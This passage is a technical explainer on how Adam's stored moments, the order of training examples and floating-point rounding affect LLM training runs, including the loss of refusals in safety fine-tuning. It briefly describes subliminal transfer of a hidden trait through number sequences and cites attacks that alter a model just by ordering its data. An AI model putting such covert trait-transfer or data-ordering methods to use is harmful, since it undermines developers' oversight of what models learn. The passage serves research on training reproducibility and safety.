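In ten updates, error on A rose from 0.40 to 0.59 in the first network and to 0.48 in the second. Safety-trained models can similarly lose refusals during later fine-tuning, so two models that pass the same safety tests could plausibly lose refusals at different speeds. A 308-weight network trained on artificial signals can't show whether this happens in practice.

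Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, exchanged the optimizer's stored averages, or moments, between copies of a language model, using subliminal learning as the test case. Xu trained one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, on number sequences from a teacher that favoured owls, and a matched copy on sequences from the ordinary model. Both used LoRA and AdamW. Xu then transferred parts of the first copy's training state into the second and continued training without the owl-favouring teacher's data.

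Copying m alone did not change the model's outputs at first, but the model's weights and internal activations then drifted away from those of the unaltered copy. To reproduce the full later difference between the two copies, Xu had to transfer both the weights and m. Together they accounted for more than 99% of the squared difference in both the training state and the preference for owls, while v contributed very little.

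Here m mattered, while v mattered in the tiny network, probably because the two experiments created different kinds of history. Xu's copies trained on similar-looking number sequences, so their gradients probably had similar sizes and differed mainly in direction, which m records. The gradients of the 308-weight networks differed greatly in size, which v records. But this division doesn't always hold. In a one-seed check on SmolLM2-135M, a smaller language model, Xu found that m and v together accounted for nearly all of the predicted effect.

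Xu also found that later training determined whether the stored difference strengthened or weakened the trait. Starting from the same difference in weights and moments, Xu built three continuations designed to pull in different directions. They changed the log-probability of the owl answer, relative to a reference answer, by −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658 on average. Of 42 continuations with randomly ordered ordinary data, 29 raised the preference and 13 lowered it. In Llama-3.2-1B, the three designed continuations had smaller effects, from −0.131 to +0.090 after eight updates, and the gaps between them were larger after sixteen.

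An auditor who inspected only the saved moments therefore couldn't tell which way they would push the model, because that also depends on the next batches. Xu's experiments are the closest of these to safety training, since they track behavioural tendencies in a fine-tuned language model. However, those tendencies were traits such as a preference for owls, and the continuations lasted only 8 to 16 updates.

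### Resetting momentum

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, tested resets in image classifiers trained with momentum, a simpler method than Adam that stores one decaying sum of past gradients. They made two copies of a network and trained both for a few steps on the same images, altered differently for each copy (for example, recoloured for one and blurred for the other). They then trained both copies on the same second batch.

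Sevetlidis and Pavlidis compared the copies' predictions before and after the second batch. Their measure was the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose that a model's predictions P after the first batch fully determined its predictions after the second, through some fixed rule Λ. Then for two copies with predictions P and Q,

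$$\mathrm{TV}(\Lambda P,\Lambda Q)\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

because applying the same rule to two distributions can't make them easier to tell apart. If the predictions do move apart during the shared batch, something other than the current predictions must have affected the outcome. That could be the momentum, or a difference in the weights that the test images don't reveal.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis ran the test in 50 set-ups, with and without resetting the momentum before the second batch.

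| Effect of the shared batch on the two copies' predictions | Momentum kept | Momentum reset |
|---|---|---|
| Moved them clearly further apart | 35 | 22 |
| Moved them clearly closer together | 12 | 25 |
| No clear change | 3 | 3 |

The reset reversed the direction of the effect in 14 set-ups. In the largest reversal, which was in a vision transformer, the distance increased by 0.056 without the reset and decreased by 0.029 with it. The copies' predictions still moved apart after the reset in 22 set-ups. The weights must have caused this, since nothing else differed between the copies. The abstract's description of the effect as collapsing after a reset is therefore too strong.

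These conditions favour a large effect from momentum. The main tests used three to six steps per batch, learning rates of 0.02 or 0.03, and momentum constants as high as 0.99, at which a gradient's weight takes 69 steps to halve. Momentum also amplified differences more when it pointed in the same direction as the next gradient (correlation of 0.41 across configurations). The tests provide good evidence that stored gradients can affect the next few steps, but little evidence about the end of a long run.

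### Tiny changes in pretraining

Liu and colleagues also made tiny random changes to the moments in their pretraining experiments. At each of ten checkpoints of their 76.8-million-weight model, they changed one of m, v or the weights by a nominal 0.00001 of its size, then trained the altered and original copies on identical batches for 200 steps. They measured the distance between the two copies' updates, divided by the size of the original copy's update. Identical updates score 0, and unrelated updates of equal length score about 1.4.

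The average distances were 0.505 after changing the weights, 0.507 after changing m and 0.529 after changing v. But distances varied widely between checkpoints. After the weight change, the distance was 0.960 at the most sensitive checkpoint and 0.039 at a stable one. At the sensitive checkpoint, the tiny weight change altered 35.7% of the most likely next tokens and 16.2% of answers on multiple-choice benchmarks after 200 steps, but barely changed the average loss. On a sample of 200 questions about everyday physics, 28 answers changed but accuracy stayed at exactly 56%.

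The near-equal averages show that training at some checkpoints amplifies almost any disturbance, whether to the weights or the moments. They don't show that the moments hold as much information as the weights, because Liu and colleagues added random noise, which carries no information about earlier training. Making the change to the weights or m a hundred times larger hardly affected how far apart the two copies' weights ended up, although larger changes to v did increase that distance.

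The learning rate predicted most of the variation in the final distance between updates. Across the ten checkpoints, its correlation with that distance was 0.984, compared with 0.640 for the sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues had designed to predict it. This is consistent with their results for OLMo-1B, a 1.5-billion-weight model that they trained at a peak learning rate of 0.00002, a fortieth of the small model's. Changing its weights or moments had a much weaker effect. After 1,000 steps, 64% of its generated texts were still identical, and average benchmark accuracy had changed by less than 0.75 percentage points.

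The OLMo-1B run is the better guide to safety fine-tuning because its learning rate was close to the 0.00003 used for supervised fine-tuning in the OLMo 2 recipe, and well above the rates in the later stages. The two models differed in size, data and starting point as well as learning rate, so the comparison doesn't prove that the lower learning rate caused the greater stability. Even in the OLMo-1B run, about a third of generated texts changed after a disturbance that no ordinary benchmark would detect.

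A further test on the larger model compared the moments' influence with that of the data. Liu and colleagues trained the model's main weight matrices with Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each matrix's momentum as a whole, and the remaining weights with AdamW. Small changes to AdamW's moments changed 1.5 to 1.9% of top predictions after 200 steps. Starting from the same checkpoint but switching to a different stream of training data changed 8.7%. A control run without either change gave identical copies, so random hardware differences didn't cause these effects.

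Liu and colleagues also tried to make training less sensitive. During the windows that their score marked as risky, they lowered the learning rate, updated v more slowly, reduced the influence of m and capped the size of each step. At the sensitive checkpoint, this cut disagreement on top predictions from 35.7% to 0.83% and raised the share of identical generated texts from 0.8% to 88.3%. It also made the model clearly worse, raising the final validation loss from 3.919 to 4.030 nats (about 12% higher perplexity), and each controlled step took 21% longer. Choosing the windows by gradient size instead worked about as well, with 0.76% disagreement and a similar loss.

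### How much of a change passes through the moments

Guo (2026), in *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions*, tried to measure the moments' share directly. Guo trained a small transformer with about 300,000 weights on mathematics and code, briefly changed the balance between the two subjects in the loss, and followed the effect through eight AdamW steps. On average, the first moment accounted for 20.9% of the resulting change in the next step's weights. In a model with about a million weights, it accounted for 20.7%.

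The delay follows from the formula for m. If one gradient changes by a small amount δ, then its contribution to the first moment k steps later is

$$\delta m_{k}=(1-\beta_1)\,\beta_1^{\,k}\,\delta$$

where k = 0 is the step at which the change occurs. If v stays fixed, the fraction of the total effect that has reached the weights after n steps is 1 − β₁ⁿ. With β₁ = 0.9, this is 10% after one step, 57% after eight and 96% after thirty. An eight-step experiment thus catches the first moment in the middle of passing on its contents.

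Ignoring this delay can make a forecast much less accurate. Guo also trained a small image network on simulated magnetic materials and calculated how its outputs would respond to such a change. The forecast's error was about 0.2% when the calculation included changes passing through the moments and 69% when it left them out. This is compatible with the 21% share in the transformer, because that figure describes contributions to a single step, while the forecast error builds up over all eight steps.

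The practical gain was small. Guo used the full calculation to choose when to emphasise mathematics and when to emphasise code, keeping the total emphasis fixed. This lowered the loss on unseen text in 10 of 12 runs, by an average of 0.0005, compared with a method that considered only the immediate AdamW step. The million-weight model improved in 9 of 12 runs, one short of the criterion Guo had set in advance.

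### When the weights decide

The strongest contrary evidence comes from much longer training. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a general rule. Its networks were one-layer transformers trained on addition and multiplication modulo 59. Networks trained from different seeds learned different internal circuits for the same task, which the study identified by the frequencies in the networks' token representations.

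One experiment treated all the weights of a network as one long vector, combined the length of one network's vector with the direction of another's, and continued training. In all 40 combinations, the final circuit resembled that of the network that supplied the direction. A further test compared fresh moments (the optimizer's stored averages) with moments from either parent network. Across both tasks and all three choices of moments, the circuit followed the direction in 119 of 120 cases. The average size of one score was between 0.48 and 0.73 with fresh moments, and changing the moments shifted that average by at most 0.08.

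Combining one parent's weights with the other's moments is a demanding test because the two parents came from different random starting points, so the moments had no natural correspondence to the weights. Even so, the mismatched moments made little difference.

The study's settings help to explain this result. It used β₂ = 0.98, so even the slower average halved a gradient's weight every 34 steps, while the circuits kept reorganising for more than a thousand steps after the networks had generalised. The imposed change in the weights was also very large, replacing the direction of the whole vector. Xu and Guo measured after only a few steps and compared states that differed much less. Both sets of results can be right, because stored gradients can strongly affect the next steps without determining which solution a network reaches a thousand steps later.

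The stored averages could still decide the outcome if they pushed training when it was balanced between two solutions. Liu and colleagues' sensitive checkpoints show that a small push can have lasting effects, so the averages' influence could last even after they decay.

### Carrying moments into a new stage

A similar calculation shows what a developer would gain or lose by carrying the moments from supervised fine-tuning into DPO. Suppose m has some value at the boundary, v is steady, and the step counter is high enough for bias correction to have disappeared. The extra movement that the old m causes over all later steps is

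$$\eta\,\frac{|m|}{\sqrt v}\,(\beta_1+\beta_1^2+\beta_1^3+\dots)=\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}\,\eta\,\frac{|m|}{\sqrt v}$$

With β₁ = 0.9, the fraction in front is 9. Carrying m over therefore adds the equivalent of at most about nine full-sized steps if past gradients were steady, and less if they were noisy, because noise makes m small compared with √v. Nine steps are 0.3% of the 2,905 updates in a DPO stage like the one in the OLMo 2 recipe.

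The second moment could matter much more. Suppose that gradients in the new stage are a third as large as in the old one and that the developer carries v over with β₂ = 0.999. Setting the new squared gradient to 1, v starts at 9 and follows

$$v_t = 1+8\,(0.999)^t$$

The first steps are a third as long as they would be if the optimizer's stored averages were reset. After 693 updates, the steps are still only 45% as long. With a constant learning rate and gradients that always point the same way, a weight would travel about 59% as far over the 2,905 updates as it would with a reset.

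The opposite case is riskier. If the new gradients are three times as large as the old ones, the carried-over v makes the first steps about three times as long as they should be once m has adjusted, and they stay at least twice as long as they should be for about 170 steps. Clipping, which limits the overall size of each gradient, would reduce the mismatch. Carrying v over thus works like a temporary change to each weight's learning rate.

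Resetting Adam's stored averages also affects training, because the first step then changes almost every weight by about the learning rate, however small its gradient. Developers usually reduce this effect by starting with a low learning rate and raising it over the first part of the stage.

Many fine-tuning stages begin by resetting the optimizer's moments, as those in the OLMo 2 recipe do. A new LoRA adapter also has to start with fresh moments because its matrices have no gradient history. If a run crashes partway through a stage, the developer needs the stored moments to continue it as before. One published recipe doesn't establish what other developers do, so a model's description should state whether each stage kept or reset its moments.

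Outsiders often have to reset the optimizer's moments because the release contains only the final weights, whatever the developer did internally. If the weights use 16-bit numbers and both moments use 32-bit numbers, including the moments would make the download five times as large. This wouldn't help with ordinary use, since the model doesn't need the moments to generate answers, but they matter to someone who wants to resume or check the original run.

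### Evidence from safety

If carrying v over acts like a change in the learning rate, evidence on learning rates and safety is relevant. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model already trained to refuse harmful requests, on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions and answers. With the original settings, the model gave harmful responses to 15.96% of harmful prompts. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and number of batches per update reduced this to 4.62%.

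Lowering the learning rate alone, with more passes through the data to compensate, cut harmful responses from 15.56% to 8.56%, while usefulness stayed similar or improved. Kim and colleagues suggest that large, noisy steps move the model out of a region of weights where it still refuses. They used a crude measure that counted a response as safe if it contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals. The training data also had a large effect. Fine-tuning on a sample from ORCA, another set of harmless instructions, left harmful responses at 0 to 0.2%.

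Kim and colleagues also kept a running average of the weights during fine-tuning,

$$\bar\theta_t=\gamma\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_t$$

where γ sets how slowly the average changes. Using these averaged weights reduced harmful responses to about 3% without any added safety data. The formula looks like the one for Adam's first moment, but it averages a different quantity. The average of the weights stays close to the original model, and so keeps more of its refusals. Adam's first moment averages gradients and contains no copy of the original weights.

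The study is therefore only indirect evidence about the moments. A different learning rate or batch size changes the whole path of the weights along with the moments, so the results can't separate their effects. The study also measured how much safety remained after fine-tuning on general instruction-following, and didn't train a model to refuse. Still, the results make it plausible that keeping or resetting v could affect safety, provided gradient sizes differ enough between stages.

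Testing this directly would require changing only the moments and then measuring refusals. Xu, Guo, and Liu and colleagues changed moments but didn't measure refusals, while Kim and colleagues measured refusals but didn't isolate the moments. A researcher could combine the two with an open recipe. The researcher would run supervised safety training twice from the same pretrained model, with different data orders, and save the complete training state of both runs. Then, from the final weights of the first run, the researcher would start five branches of DPO:

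| Branch | Moments at the start | DPO batches |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over | First run's own m, v and step counter | Original order |
| Reset | Zero moments and zero counter | Original order |
| Exchanged m | Second run's m; the rest from the first run | Original order |
| Exchanged v | Second run's v; the rest from the first run | Original order |
| Reshuffled | Zero moments and zero counter | New order |

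The second run provides realistic moments, and each one corresponds to a weight in the first run because both runs started from the same model. Exchanging v is safer than zeroing v alone. If the researcher zeroed v but kept a high step counter, Adam would not correct for the missing history, and the first step could be about 32 times too large.

The researcher would measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps and at the end of training. Answers would be compared prompt by prompt, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. The researcher would then give the finished models the same harmless fine-tuning to see whether some lose their refusals faster. The experiment would need several pairs of starting runs, since a single pair might be at an unusually sensitive or stable point.

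The calculations above predict that exchanging m will have little effect by the end and that keeping or resetting v will matter mainly if the gradients change size at the boundary. The reshuffled branch would provide a baseline for judging any such effect. If carrying over the moments changed refusals no more than reshuffling the examples did, a developer could treat it as ordinary run-to-run variation. If it changed them much more, anyone reproducing the safety training would need to know what happened to the moments between stages.

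## How much does the order of the training examples matter?

Order noise is the spread in outcomes caused only by shuffling the same training examples differently. The reshuffled branch in the experiment above would provide this baseline. The size of order noise depends partly on the optimizer's memory of past gradients. As the learning rate falls, order noise shrinks very quickly with plain gradient descent but much more slowly with momentum or AdamW.

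### Two batches in either order

Suppose a model at weights θ₀ takes one plain gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B. Let g_A and g_B be the two gradients at θ₀. The first step moves the weights by −ηg_A, so the program computes B's gradient at a slightly different point. The matrix H_B of second derivatives describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move, and the gradient at the new point is about g_B − ηH_B g_A. Adding up the two steps for each order gives

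$$\theta_{AB}\approx\theta_0-\eta(g_A+g_B)+\eta^2H_Bg_A$$

$$\theta_{BA}\approx\theta_0-\eta(g_A+g_B)+\eta^2H_Ag_B$$

The terms in η are identical, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its parts, but the terms in η² differ. Sweeney (2026) proves in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* that the remaining terms are of order η³, provided the loss is smooth near θ₀ and the learning rate is small. The effect of reordering the examples therefore scales with the square of the learning rate, so a learning rate ten times smaller makes the effect about a hundred times smaller.

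Momentum changes how much the order matters. In a simple example, a single weight starts at 0, batch A pulls it toward 1, and batch B pulls it toward −1. Each gradient is the weight minus the batch's target. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, A moves the weight to 0.1 and B then moves it to −0.01. In the other order, the weight ends at +0.01. With momentum, the optimizer also keeps a first moment m that starts at zero. At each step it updates m = 0.9m + 0.1g, where g is the gradient, and moves the weight by −ηm, where η is the learning rate. The table gives the distance between the final weights under the two orders.

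| | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Momentum | 0.018 | 0.0018 |

At the higher learning rate, plain gradient descent and momentum are about equally sensitive to order. At the lower rate, momentum is nine times as sensitive as plain gradient descent, although its steps are much smaller. The weight ends on the side of the last batch under plain gradient descent, but on the side of the first batch under momentum, because that batch has had two steps to affect it.

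### Why memory makes order a first-order effect

As in the calculation for Guo's experiments, a fraction 1 − βⁿ of a gradient's effect reaches the weights within n steps. In a window of K steps, the gradient at step r has K − r + 1 steps in which to act, so its influence within the window is

$$W_r=1-\beta^{K-r+1}$$

With β = 0.9 and a window of four steps, the four batches have weights of 0.344, 0.271, 0.190 and 0.100. Moving the first batch to the end cuts its influence within the window by more than two-thirds. These weights multiply η, so swapping two batches changes the result in proportion to η. Plain gradient descent gives every position a weight of 1, so the first-order terms cancel.

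AdamW behaves similarly. In a 16-step window that begins after 100 steps of training, with β₁ = 0.9, the weight falls from 0.815 for the first batch to 0.100 for the last. Bias correction has almost no effect by then. Lowering the learning rate makes every step smaller but does not even out the weights, because the optimizer still decays its first moment by a tenth at each step.

If v stays fixed during the window, there is an exact formula for the first-order part of the order noise. Let a full step on batch i change the measured loss by an amount ηφᵢ, and let σ_φ be the standard deviation of φ across the batches. Over all possible shuffles, the standard deviation of the final loss is, to first order,

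$$\sigma_{\text{order}}\approx\eta\,\sigma_\phi\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}\sum_{r=1}^{K}(W_r-\bar W)^2}$$

where W̄ is the average weight. For the 16-step window the square root is about 0.90. Order noise is then slightly smaller than the spread between batches in the effect of one full step. Sorted data gives the most extreme results. If half the batches are mathematics and half are code, and all batches on a subject have the same effect, then running all the mathematics first and running all the code first give results about 6.5 standard deviations apart.

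The argument applies to a short window of fixed length, with every gradient measured at one fixed training state. It also needs a nonzero coefficient, so the batches must differ in how they affect the measured quantity. If every batch moved that quantity equally, φ would have no spread and the first-order effect would vanish. For AdamW, v must also stay clearly above zero for the weights that matter, because dividing by a value near zero makes the update change abruptly.

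### Testing the prediction

Researchers checked the prediction on Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on mathematics and code until the optimizer had built up a history, then saved the weights, both optimizer moments and the step counter. From that state, they replayed the same 16 batches in many orders and at several learning rates. The replay was deterministic to the last bit, so any difference between runs at the same learning rate could only come from the order of the batches.

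They then measured the slope of the variance between training orders against the learning rate, with both on logarithmic scales. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a first-order effect should give a slope of 2 and a second-order effect a slope of 4.

| Optimizer | Predicted slope | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 4 | 4.00 |
| Momentum with fixed β | 2 | 2.00 |
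| AdamW | 2 | 1.83 |

Halving the learning rate would thus cut the standard deviation of order noise by three-quarters under plain gradient descent, but only by about half under AdamW. The AdamW cut is slightly less than half, probably because v also changes with the order of the batches.

In a control that supports this explanation, the researchers tied the optimizer's memory to the learning rate, so that halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of steps the memory covered. This brought back the second-order behaviour, though it should have made little difference if the effect came from momentum in general. Across five learning rates and four combinations of model and data, the variance slope was 3.94 with the adjusted memory, 3.83 with plain gradient descent and 1.20 with ordinary AdamW. The AdamW figure is below 2 because these runs warmed up separately at each learning rate,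 which changed how much the batches differed from one another. Correcting for that raised it to 1.86. The control identifies the cause of the effect, but developers don't normally adjust the memory this way.

The formula for AdamW predicted the ranking of orders better than the size of the differences between them. In tests with 64 orders each, the correlation between its predictions and the actual results ranged from 0.75 to 0.98, but the actual differences were 62 to 80% as large as predicted.

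At the learning rates people use, the correction for curvature is often at least as large as the first-order effect. This was true in 127 of 192 tests on models with 70 million to 14 billion weights, with windows of 16 to 64 steps. The effect of curvature adds up over longer windows, while the extra influence of early batches levels off. The theory explains why order noise persists at low learning rates, but a developer can't use it alone to forecast the noise of a whole run.

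Sweeney used only the second-order term for plain gradient descent to predict which order of two datasets would give the lower loss on a third. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with one step per dataset, the prediction was right in 98.1% of supervised fine-tuning tests and 98.9% of DPO tests. With 20 steps per dataset, these figures fell to 73.1% and 72.2%. On Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy after 20 steps was 81.5% with plain gradient descent but 57.1% with AdamW, compared with 50% for guessing. A first attempt to include Adam's moments reached only 59.6% after 10 steps. The lower accuracy with AdamW would be expected if its memory adds an effect that the second-order term leaves out, although AdamW differs from plain gradient descent in other ways too.

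The image classifiers in the reset experiments described above give some independent support. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also trained them on two batches in both orders and compared the predictions. The gap between the predictions grew as the number of steps per batch rose from one to six, and it usually grew more slowly when the momentum was reset between batches. For plain gradient descent, *Learning to Shuffle* (2026) reports that different ways of shuffling gave almost indistinguishable results at very small learning rates on three standard datasets.

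### When one shuffle reverses a comparison

Noise from example order matters most when a developer compares two recipes that are nearly equally good. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA and AdamW for 512 steps on each of two data mixes, one half mathematics and half code, the other 70% mathematics and 30% code. They ran each mix with 25 different shuffles and measured the loss on a fixed set of held-out text from both subjects. They then compared every run of one mix with every run of the other and counted how often the mix with the lower average loss had the higher loss.

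| Learning rate | Average gap in loss (first mix minus second) | Order noise (standard deviation) | Gap divided by noise | Pairs with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | +0.00159 | 0.00111 | 1.43 | 16.5% |
| 0.0001 | +0.00083 | 0.00168 | 0.49 | 33.0% |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 0.30 | 43.7% |

At the highest learning rate, a developer who ran each mix once would have picked the mix with the worse average almost as often as by tossing a coin. The error rates at the three learning rates are close to what a normal distribution would give for the same gaps and noise, about 16%, 36% and 42%. Quadrupling the learning rate multiplied the noise by 3.8, close to the 4 expected from a first-order effect and far from the 16 expected from a second-order one. However, three learning rates are too few to establish this pattern for runs this long, and the noise did not grow evenly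 between them.

A standard calculation gives the number of shuffles needed. Let σ be the order noise and Δ the true gap between the recipes. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the gap, each side needs about

$$n=2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\approx15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. The factor of 2 is there because both averages are noisy, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the chance of detection. Applied to the three learning rates above, the formula gives about 8, 66 and 175 shuffles a side.

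By that standard, 25 shuffles of each mix were enough only at the lowest learning rate. The standard error of the average gap was about 0.28σ, so the gaps at the two higher rates were only 1.7 and 1.1 standard errors from zero. The reversal at the highest rate, where the first mix did better, could be noise. The figures of 66 and 175 are equally uncertain because they were calculated from those estimated gaps. A developer planning an experiment would do better to set Δ to the smallest gap that would change a decision and estimate σ from a few trial runs. But five trial runs still leave σ uncertain by roughly a third, and the required number of runs depends on σ².

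By the same formula, a gap four times the noise needs only one run per side, though a single run can't reveal how large the noise is. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025), a paper on training models with their own answers, repeated its method with nine data orders across two mathematics models, and all nine runs beat their baselines. Large improvements of this kind persist when the data is reshuffled, but the ranking of methods with similar results may change.

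Changing the random seed doesn't always change the order of the training examples. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, reports error bars from three seeds and notes that its training program never passed the seed to the routine that shuffles the data. All three runs used the same batches in the same order, so the error bars include variation from the initial weights and dropout but not from the order of the data. To measure the effect of order, a researcher has to keep the other seeds fixed, change only the shuffle, and check that the order changed.

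The effects of random data order and random initial weights don't simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models with 300 million weights under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0072 when only the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0082 when both did. Two independent sources of these sizes would together have given about 0.0105. Five models per condition give only rough estimates, but the results suggest that either source alone produces most of the variation seen when both vary. Fixing the initial weights, as fine-tuning largely does, may therefore remove less of the randomness than one would expect.

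Repeated runs take a lot of compute for large models. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which studies uncertainty in benchmark scores, proposes using the variation among the last few checkpoints of one run as a substitute that takes less compute. This measures how much a score fluctuates near the end of a single run, so it can miss cases where two shuffles of the training data lead to different but stable results.

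### What happens over a long run

Much of the first-order effect of momentum is temporary. At the end of a 16-step window, the first moment still holds most of the last batch's gradient, and the following steps apply the rest. In a 512-step run with a constant learning rate, every batch except the last 43 has a weight above 0.99. As a run gets longer, the square root in the formula for order noise therefore levels off at about 2.1. If the batches' effects stayed the same throughout, momentum alone would add at most about twice as much noise as the spread in the effect of one full step.

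Other consequences of order last longer. AdamW divides each gradient by the square root of v at the time, so a batch that arrives while v is small has a permanently larger effect. Momentum also changes the path the weights take, which changes the gradients computed along it. A learning-rate schedule makes a batch's position matter directly, even for plain gradient descent, because a batch near the end of a falling schedule gets a smaller step than one near the beginning. For a linear fall to zero over 512 steps, the corresponding square root is about 6.5, three times the limit for momentum. In practice, later training can undo earlier steps, so this figure only indicates the scale of the effect.

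Such lasting effects add up to more by the end of a run if the order has the same bias throughout. Over N short windows, the combined effect of a consistent bias grows like N, because every window pushes the result in the same direction. If the data is instead shuffled independently for each window, the effects partly cancel and their total grows like √N. The DPO stage in the OLMo 2 recipe has 2,905 updates, or about 182 windows of 16 steps, so a consistent bias could have 13 or 14 times the total effect of independent shuffles with equally large effects per window.

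The difference becomes clearer at low learning rates. If a developer halves the learning rate and doubles the number of steps, so that the weights move about as far, a first-order effect that averages out shrinks by a factor of √2, but one that accumulates stays the same size. Both results assume that the effect of an early disturbance fades as training continues. Neither would be reliable at the sensitive checkpoints that Liu and colleagues found in pretraining, where tiny disturbances grew instead.

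A consistent bias can arise if a developer sorts examples by source or difficulty, joins datasets end to end without mixing them, or repeats one unlucky order in every pass. *Muon Attains $\mathcal{O}(\varepsilon^{-3})$ Iteration Complexity under Shuffling* (2026) compared fixed and reshuffled orders in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A fixed order worked about as well as reshuffling when each batch was a random mixture, but substantially worse when the images were sorted by digit. Reshuffling before every pass protects against these accidents but not against an attacker who controls the data pipeline. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) showed that such an attacker can change a model's behaviour just by choosing the order of its training data.

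### From held-out loss to refusals

The Llama comparison measured loss on mathematics and code, and the replay tests also used ordinary text. Neither involved training a model to refuse harmful requests or counting refusals. The first-order effect carries over to safety fine-tuning only if batches differ in how they change the model's tendency to refuse, which is likely when harmless instructions and refusal examples are mixed. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against the loss of refusals in fine-tuning, found that the gradients for the user's task and for safety conflicted in a large fraction of steps. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) addresses the same conflict by removing the part of the task gradient that opposes safety. A dataset containing only similar refusals would probably have less spread between batches, and so less order noise of this kind.

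The effect must also be large enough to change what the model writes. The theory describes quantities that change smoothly, such as the log-probability of beginning an answer with a refusal, but a refusal rate counts each answer as either a refusal or not. A small shift matters only for prompts where the model was already close to switching between refusing and complying, as with the near-tied tokens in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A difference of 0.004 in held-out loss, about one standard deviation at the highest learning rate in the Llama comparison, therefore can't be converted into a number of lost refusals.

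Finally, the effect has to last through the rest of training. The effect of an unlucky order in the last few dozen steps has little time to fade, while the effect of one early in supervised fine-tuning may disappear during DPO. Existing safety results don't separate these possibilities. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that harmful compliance differed by up to 26 percentage points between seeds, but a seed can change more than the order. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) report that reordering whole tasks or blocks of data also affects refusals, but that is a much larger change than reshuffling one dataset.

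The seed-budget formula doesn't depend on these assumptions about mechanism and works with any measured spread that is roughly normal. If reshuffling changed a model's refusal rate with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, detecting a 2-point difference between two safety datasets would take about 36 runs for each dataset, and detecting a 6-point difference would take about 4. Sweeney also suggests choosing an order deliberately by expressing the capability to be protected as a loss and predicting which order is better for that loss. A developer could do this with a loss on refusals, but would still have to train in both orders and count the refusals because the results with AdamW were weak.

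## Why do runs with the same seed differ, and can it be prevented?

The replay tests above worked because only the order of the batches could change between runs. In ordinary training, though, a developer can fix the seed, the data and every setting, train twice on the same machine and still get different weights. Chang and colleagues saw this in repeated pretraining and post-training runs. The weights differ because a seed doesn't control how GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, add and round numbers.

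### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of the numbers in training with a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If the machine adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. The machine rounds correctly at every step in both cases, but neither result is the exact sum, 1008.

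Real formats keep only a few more digits. FP32, or single precision, keeps about seven, and BF16, in which many models store their weights, keeps between two and three. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that in single precision (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻⁶. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their true sum is zero, but the test produced 102 different answers, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

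In a language model, every entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms, and every gradient is a sum over tokens and examples. A GPU splits a long sum among its cores and then combines the partial results. If each core adds its share as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on timing. Floating-point rounding depends on that order, so the same program can give different results on the same machine.

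Thinking Machines point out that the order of addition varies less often than people assume. The usual software adds in a fixed order when a model only computes its outputs. The main exception in language-model training is attention's backward pass, which computes its gradients. Many groups of cores contribute to the same gradient, and the fast version adds their contributions in whatever order they finish. A fine-tuning run can therefore vary even on a machine where the finished model's computations would not.

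Some differences come from bugs. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on a thousand GPUs at ByteDance in which a timing error in one routine corrupted a few rows of a gradient on a single GPU. At the next step, the loss differed from a correct run's by 0.00001. The error then spread to most of the GPUs, and engineers spent five days on experiments without finding the cause. If two supposedly identical runs always differ a little, a developer can't tell harmless rounding from the first sign of a fault like this one.

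### Differences between machines

Other causes make runs differ only when the hardware differs. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, had to remove all of these causes to train a model whose training steps give identical results on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs.

One cause is fused multiply-add, a single instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds once. Multiplying and then adding in separate steps rounds twice. Suppose a chip computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60, rounding to three significant digits. The exact product is 5.6088. The two-step version rounds it to 5.61 and gets 0.01, while the fused version gets 0.0088. Usually only the last digit differs, but subtracting nearly equal numbers can make the gap much larger, as it does here. Compilers choose which version to use, and the choice varies by chip.

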